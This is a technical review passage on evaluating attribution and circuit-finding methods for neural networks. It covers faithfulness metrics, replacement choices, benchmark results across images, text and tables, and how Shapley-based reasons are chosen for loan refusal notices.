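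Circuit-finding methods also disagree with each other, much as attribution methods do. When two methods each found a circuit for the same task, on average only 23% of the attention heads and MLP layers in either circuit were in both. The circuits that one method, EAP-IG, found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These circuits were important to the model, but they revealed little about how it did any one task.

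Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with a difference of 29.4 points. But they varied so much between examples that the neurons found in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 4% of an example's circuit. Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap between tasks may reflect general-purpose mechanisms that the model reuses, rather than a fault in the methods.

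### The replacement problem inside the network

To test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the average of some measure of performance, and "nothing" means that every part has been replaced. Basu and Chakraborty's retention measure for rationales has the same form, and the same question arises of what to put in place of the missing parts. The usual choices are zero, the part's average value over many prompts, or its value on another prompt.

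The most studied circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The original paper reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested it with other reasonable choices of what to remove from the model and what to replace it with. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

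*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) also tested the circuit, and reported how often it matched the model's answer separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

| Replacement for parts outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from another prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
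| Constants trained to preserve the model's output | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

The faithfulness score depends heavily on the replacement, but even a high score can be misleading. The test has only two possible answers, both names, so a circuit that always picked the right one would match all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors. The circuit comes close to this in the first and third rows. It matches more errors in the second row, but perhaps only because it makes more mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues restored selected attention heads at 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. The original circuit had therefore left out parts that helped determine the model's answers.

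Even when a model's whole mechanism is known, it doesn't settle which replacement value is right for testing a connection. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program that reports the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character. Replacing that connection's value with zero destroys the position and breaks the program, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. But it doesn't belong if its value is replaced with the one from another prompt, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in every prompt. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

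The same thing can happen in trained models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that if both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, activation patching misses the parts that copy the name. In early experiments, good scores were easier to get with patching than with replacement by averages, but the circuits were less satisfactory. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that different ways of altering the prompt can lead to different circuits for the same model and task. However, Li and Subramani's findings held when they repeated their main experiments with averages instead of zeros.

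Circuit tracing uses a corrected substitute that produces exactly the same output as the original model for the prompt under study. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, as with the two adders. To check, they compared the influence of one unit on another in the graph with the effect of suppressing the first unit in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the substitute and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The method also can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, because it holds the attention weights fixed. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

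These methods still provide better evidence about mechanism than any input attribution, because researchers can use them to identify an intermediate step, change it and check the result.

### Scoring interactions

Interaction methods are a middle course. They stay with the input but also score pairs or groups of features. If v(S) is the model score with only the features in S present, a simple measure for features i and j is

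v(i and j) − v(i alone) − v(j alone) + v(neither)

For the tens digit of 36 + 59, this gives 1 for the two ones digits and 0 for every other pair. Shapley values had split the carry into two unexplained halves, but here it appears as a joint effect of the 6 and the 9. This is useful information about the function, but it isn't evidence of carrying, since the lookup program has the same interaction.

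Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods on small networks trained to recognise artificial languages. In one of these languages, a string is well formed only if its first two symbols are identical, so a network with perfect accuracy must use them together. A faithful method should give that pair a high score. Some methods recovered such rules, but only with particular settings, including particular replacements for missing symbols. Success on these languages didn't reliably predict success on English sentences.

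The paper's main results are for LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, but transformers gave similar results. The paper explains that the architecture matters little because its procedure treats the network as a black box. Two quite different kinds of network can therefore show the same interactions.

### What input evidence establishes

Evidence from the input limits which mechanisms are possible. If replacing 59 with 58 changes the answer from 95 to 94, the answer depends on that number under that replacement, so any correct account of the mechanism must include a route from the number to the answer. If replacing a feature leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still process that feature, because its effect may be redundant or cancel out.

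Attributions can also suggest what to examine more closely. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions got positive attributions and the insides got negative ones, which they took as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. Researchers could test this by altering the boundaries or by looking inside the network for parts that respond to them.

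In another case, a model that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target gave several atoms in the same molecule identical attributions, even though they were bonded to different atoms. This seemed odd because an atom's neighbours ought to matter, so the researchers inspected the network's architecture. They found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically to the prediction.

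## How should one choose a method?

The right method depends on what someone wants to learn from the attribution. A lender explaining a refusal and a developer looking for spurious features are interested in different changes to the input, so it makes sense to decide what question to ask before comparing methods.

1. State the question, including the change of input it concerns.
2. If running the model on changed inputs answers the question, do that and stop.
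3. Otherwise, choose a test that makes the same kind of change, with replacements that suit the question.
4. List the methods that the available access and budget allow.
5. Compare them on the same model and the same inputs, with a random ranking as a control.
6. Repeat the comparison with replacements that none of the methods was tuned to.
7. Try the leading method on a known-answer model, one built so that the features it uses are known in advance.
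8. Report the settings along with the results.

### From a question to a test

| Question | Change | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Would this applicant's score rise with a slightly higher income? | A small rise in income | Run the model with several incomes |
| Why did this applicant score lower than people who just qualified? | Their values in place of the applicant's | Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, with those people as the reference |
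| Which sentences in a document led to this answer? | Removing sentences | Occlusion or ContextCite |
| Does the classifier rely on anything in the background? | Replacing patches of the picture | Several methods and replacements |
| How does the model work out the answer? | Changing internal values | Activation patching, not an input attribution |

Direct queries settle the first question. The fourth needs an attribution, because nobody can query a background detail they haven't thought of.

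Some questions also determine what should replace the removed features. If mud might cover a car's camera, the test should use dark patches. For the question about people who just qualified, the test should use those people's values. The background question has no natural replacement, so it is better to use at least two with different weaknesses, such as a constant colour and a blur.

### Access and cost

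Sarpong and Commey list how computation grows for each method. This table simplifies their list and adds typical numbers from the studies described earlier.

| Access | Methods | Work for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Occlusion | One run per feature or patch |
| Outputs only | LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE | One run per altered copy, often thousands |
| Weights | Gradient, gradient times input, LRP, Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass |
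| Weights | SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per noisy copy or step, often 20 to 300 |
| The trees of a tree ensemble | TreeSHAP | About T·L·D² steps for T trees with L leaves each and depth D |

For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, TreeSHAP takes about 800,000 simple steps.

If two methods on the list disagree, the cause may be a difference in settings. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same model score and use the same features, then comparing their reference inputs and how they define an absent feature, and then rerunning each with more samples. The disagreement can be attributed to the methods themselves only if it remains after these checks.

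### An invented comparison

In a hypothetical example, a developer has an image classifier, two attribution methods and 200 photographs. For each photograph, the developer runs a deletion test on each method's ranking and on a random ranking, then counts how often each method beats the random ranking. A method no better than random would win about half the time.

| Replacement | Method A wins (95% interval) | Method B wins (95% interval) |
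|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 84% (79 to 89) | 82% (77 to 87) |
| Blur | 61% (54 to 68) | 79% (73 to 85) |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for a proportion p,

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/200)

Method B is the safer choice, even though A has the top score. A's lead with zeros is only four photographs, which could easily be chance. With blur, B wins on 158 photographs and A on 122. Since both methods explain the same photographs, the fairest comparison uses only those on which one method won and the other lost. If the wins overlap in the way least favourable to B, there are 120 such photographs, of which B wins 78 and A wins 42. If the methods were equally good, the difference between those two counts would have a standard deviation of √120, or about 11, so a lead of 36 is very unlikely to be chance.

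Method A may have done well when pixels were replaced with zeros because it uses a black reference image, or because its inventors trained it on zeros. If the developer only cares about a camera whose broken pixels turn black, the blur result matters much less, and the method that needs less compute would do. If the developer wants to know what the classifier relies on in general, a method that works with only one replacement is a risky choice.

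With 20 removal steps, the whole comparison takes about 24,000 classifier runs. Using several random rankings per photograph would make the control less dependent on chance, and the random maps should be about as smooth as the real ones.

The developer could then check B by adding a small mark to the training photographs of one class and retraining a copy of the classifier. If covering the mark changes the copy's predictions, B should highlight the mark. If it did not, its win rates would not be a good reason to use it. For tabular data, *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small handmade models for such checks, including one in which extra features cancel the effects of others.

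### Images

Published comparisons can narrow the choice of method, but they rarely settle it. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which also uses a vision transformer but was trained to match pictures to captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images, and ranked the methods by their average position on six measures of faithfulness, localization and stability. Across all the data, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad ranked above only Random Direction Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths and serves as a lower bound.

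An average over six measures is hard to use for choosing a faithful method because a stable but unfaithful map can score well on it. The areas under the insertion and deletion curves for ImageNet are more useful. The last three columns of this table show the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, difference | ViT-Base, difference | CLIP, difference |
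|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.481 | 0.264 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.136 |
| Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.329 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.230 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.144 |
| Random Direction Integrated Gradients | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.059 |

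No method leads on all three networks. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion area of the 11 methods but the worst deletion area, even worse than the random-direction method. Someone who used only one of these metrics would choose or reject Grad-CAM depending on which one they used.

Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies had a difference within 0.05 of the best on every network. It was also fairly stable. Its sensitivity (the largest change in the map when a little noise was added to the picture) was between 0.15 and 0.20, compared with 0.77 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad. It therefore seems a good first candidate for these networks. However, Kowsar and colleagues published only one deletion and one insertion area per method, so their results don't show how it would do with another replacement. They also left out RISE and Expected Gradients, which did well in earlier comparisons.

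The best method varied more on medical images. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient tied for first on CT scans and came first on ultrasound, SmoothGrad led on eye images, and Guided Backpropagation led on skin images. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM led on CT scans, eye images and microscopy. On CLIP, occlusion led on skin images, microscopy and ultrasound. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradients are less reliable on CLIP because it was not trained to separate classes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

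Some of these wins mean little. The ultrasound collection has only 156 test images, and the winning gradient's deletion area there (0.915) was higher than its insertion area (0.855). On one of the two collections of eye images, ResNet-50 put nearly every image in the same class.

The published ranks are also inconsistent. Kowsar and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad for CLIP on natural images because of its average rank of 2.83, but its average rank in the benchmark's supplementary tables is 5.50, and another method is first. In the same tables, Guided Backpropagation is first for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although it often fails the randomisation check. Two of the six measures are defined differently but have identical values in every row of the ImageNet tables, so the averages appear to count one result twice. The selection guide that Kowsar and colleagues derive from these ranks is best used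 to find candidates, and they advise checking any choice on the network and images in question.

### Text

For language models, there is less evidence and no method is clearly best. Sarpong and Commey name preferred methods for most kinds of data but leave the entry for large language models blank, calling attribution for them largely an open problem. Huang and Chan found no dominant method for sufficiency when every method kept the same amount of text.

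In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, attention weights beat random words more often than the gradient did in 25 of 28 combinations of model and English task. That makes attention a reasonable candidate that takes little compute, but replacing words instead of deleting them reversed the order in at least one case. Results also varied by language. With deletion, attention on GPT-2 won 65.4% of the time in Hindi and 15.8% in French, so a test on English text is not enough for a product used in other languages. Basu and Chakraborty left out Integrated Gradients for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. On small text classifiers, where memory is less of a problem, Integrated Gradients and LIME are better starting points because they did well on texts assembled from passages of different classes.

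When a model writes out several steps before its answer, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, which traces influence from the answer back through the earlier generated text to the prompt. Adding CAGE to five existing attribution methods improved results in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by an average of 11%. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. CAGE's developers ran these tests themselves. Because the tests compare each method with and without CAGE, they are better evidence for adding CAGE than for choosing any of the five methods.

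Huang and Chan also offer two versions of their test for different questions. In the first, the model recomputes its attention after some words are removed, which shows what it could do without them. Someone deciding whether to delete a paragraph from a prompt would want this version. The second keeps the attention weights from the full text, which shows more directly what the content of those words contributed to the original answer.

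### Tables

For tree ensembles, Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP with absent features replaced by values from other rows. They consider LIME and Kernel SHAP competitive for other models. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports that Kernel SHAP, with absent features replaced the same way, often scored highest on faithfulness, ahead of LIME and the paper's own new method, although the new method led on one measure.

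In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) compared five methods on data generated from known formulas. Each dataset had 20 columns, only five or six of which affected the label. The numbers are rank correlations with the correct attributions, averaged over four repeats.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
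| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

LIME was nearly the best method on the linear data and the worst on the other two datasets, as one would expect from a method that fits a linear formula. On the data with interactions, it gave 63% of its total attribution to irrelevant columns, only slightly better than the 70% they would get if every column received the same attribution. SHAP gave them 50% and AGOP-IxG 40%.

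AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, and the test may favour it. The method multiplies the gradient for one input by a matrix built from the gradients of all the training examples, which pulls the attribution towards columns that matter on average. The answer key comes from the formula that generated the data, not from the network. The networks in the two harder tasks reached 100% accuracy on noisy training labels, so they must have learned some of the noise and may have used irrelevant columns. If so, a faithful attribution would give those columns some credit and score lower as a result. The key for these tasks is also a form of gradient times input, which favours AGOP-IxG over SHAP.

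The five methods scored almost the same when Katakam ran ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on two real datasets. The areas ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 for census incomes and from 0.374 to 0.383 for credit card defaults, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients came first on incomes but fourth on defaults, where LIME came first. These gaps are so small that running time and the choice of reference input are better reasons to prefer one method. SHAP took about 33 seconds on each generated dataset, LIME 15 and Integrated Gradients 2.

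### Choosing between conflicting tests

Nobody can run every available test. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, without finding a standard that researchers agree on. When two tests prefer different explanations, Shanklin and colleagues propose comparing the choices that went into each test instead of asking which test is correct. They write many tests of an explanation e in the form

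F(e) = 𝒜 over ω ∼ ν of [ℓ(ω)]

Here ν determines which comparisons ω to make between the real input and altered ones, ℓ determines how to judge each result, and 𝒜 determines how to combine the judgements.

| Test | Comparison | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the score | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall | Average |
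| Insertion | The top features alone, at many lengths | A high score | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes | A fall close to the predicted one | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Falls that track the attributions | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests disagree because an attribution can be read as different claims about the model. If a doctor takes a highlighted lesion to mean that the lesion was enough for the diagnosis, sufficiency is the test to use. If the doctor takes it to mean that the diagnosis depended on the lesion, comprehensiveness is more suitable. The lesion can be enough for the diagnosis without the diagnosis depending on it when another part of the scan supports the same diagnosis.

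How to combine the errors also depends on the use. An average suits a developer who wants a generally reliable method, but the largest error may matter more where one badly wrong prediction could do harm. Choosing method B for its higher worst result follows the same reasoning.

This approach explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. A test can suit the question and still measure the answer badly, as when scattered black squares make ResNet-50 classify an image as a maze. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including the replacement, may be about measurement rather than meaning. Even with the right kind of test, one still needs the random ranking and the second replacement.

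### Loan refusal notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that United States lenders must send to applicants they refuse. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

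Their example is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors such as credit history, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice names the k factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice N with the highest value of

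F(N) = Corr over D of (s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k)

where s is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse for the applicant, and D is a random group of factors that take the reference profile's values. The groups have the same relative weights as in Kernel SHAP. A notice does well if the predicted risk falls most when D contains many of the factors it names.

The setting gives good reasons for choosing a particular reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with someone who qualified. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, which favours a comparison with someone who only just qualified. The official interpretation supports this with an example that uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, although it also allows comparison with all applicants. The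 Wells Fargo procedure permits a reference near the passing score, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile for every feature.

The choice of reference profile can change the first reason on the notice. In the earlier lending model, each thousand dollars of income adds 2 points, and the applicant earns $50,000. Suppose the applicant also has a missed payment, which subtracts 10 points, and neither reference profile has one. Compared with someone who earns $80,000, the applicant loses 60 points on income, so income comes first. Compared with someone who just qualified on $52,000, the applicant loses only 4 points on income, so the missed payment comes first.

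How a method should treat interactions is still an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

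Ranking factors by their individual effects would select both factors in the interaction, although correcting the second adds nothing once the first is corrected. A third rule would be to choose the pair whose joint correction helps most.

| Rule | Reasons on the notice | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Individual effects | Credit history, credit use | 4 |
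| Joint effect | Late payments, and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

The joint rule is practical, since choosing four reasons from 20 factors requires checking only 4,845 sets. It seems to serve applicants best in this example, but it can't decide between credit history and credit use. The regulation also doesn't define "principal reasons" as the set with the largest joint improvement. Individual effects also fail in the OR case, where correcting one factor changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values should explain why shares of responsibility ought to determine which reasons an applicant sees. They leave the procedure's rules for judging and combining the comparisons to future work.

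### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions:

1. the model, its training and the model score;
2. what counts as a feature, and any smoothing, rescaling or removal of signs before display;
3. the reference input, or the distribution it comes from;
4. the method's definition of an absent feature, or the way it draws altered copies;
5. the path or the sampling scheme;
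6. which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks;
7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty;
8. the result of a check that randomises the model's weights or the training labels;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that are likely in this setting.

The seventh item would have helped readers of the image benchmark. For Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies, Kowsar and colleagues report 50 steps and 25 copies in the main text, or 1,250 gradient computations per image, but 25 steps and 5 copies in the supplement, or 125, a tenth as many. A reader who wants to use the method can't tell which settings produced the published scores.

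The checklist does not require a random ranking or a second replacement in the faithfulness test, so the inventor of method A could complete all ten items and report only the 84%. A more useful report would name the replacements and give all four win rates with their intervals.
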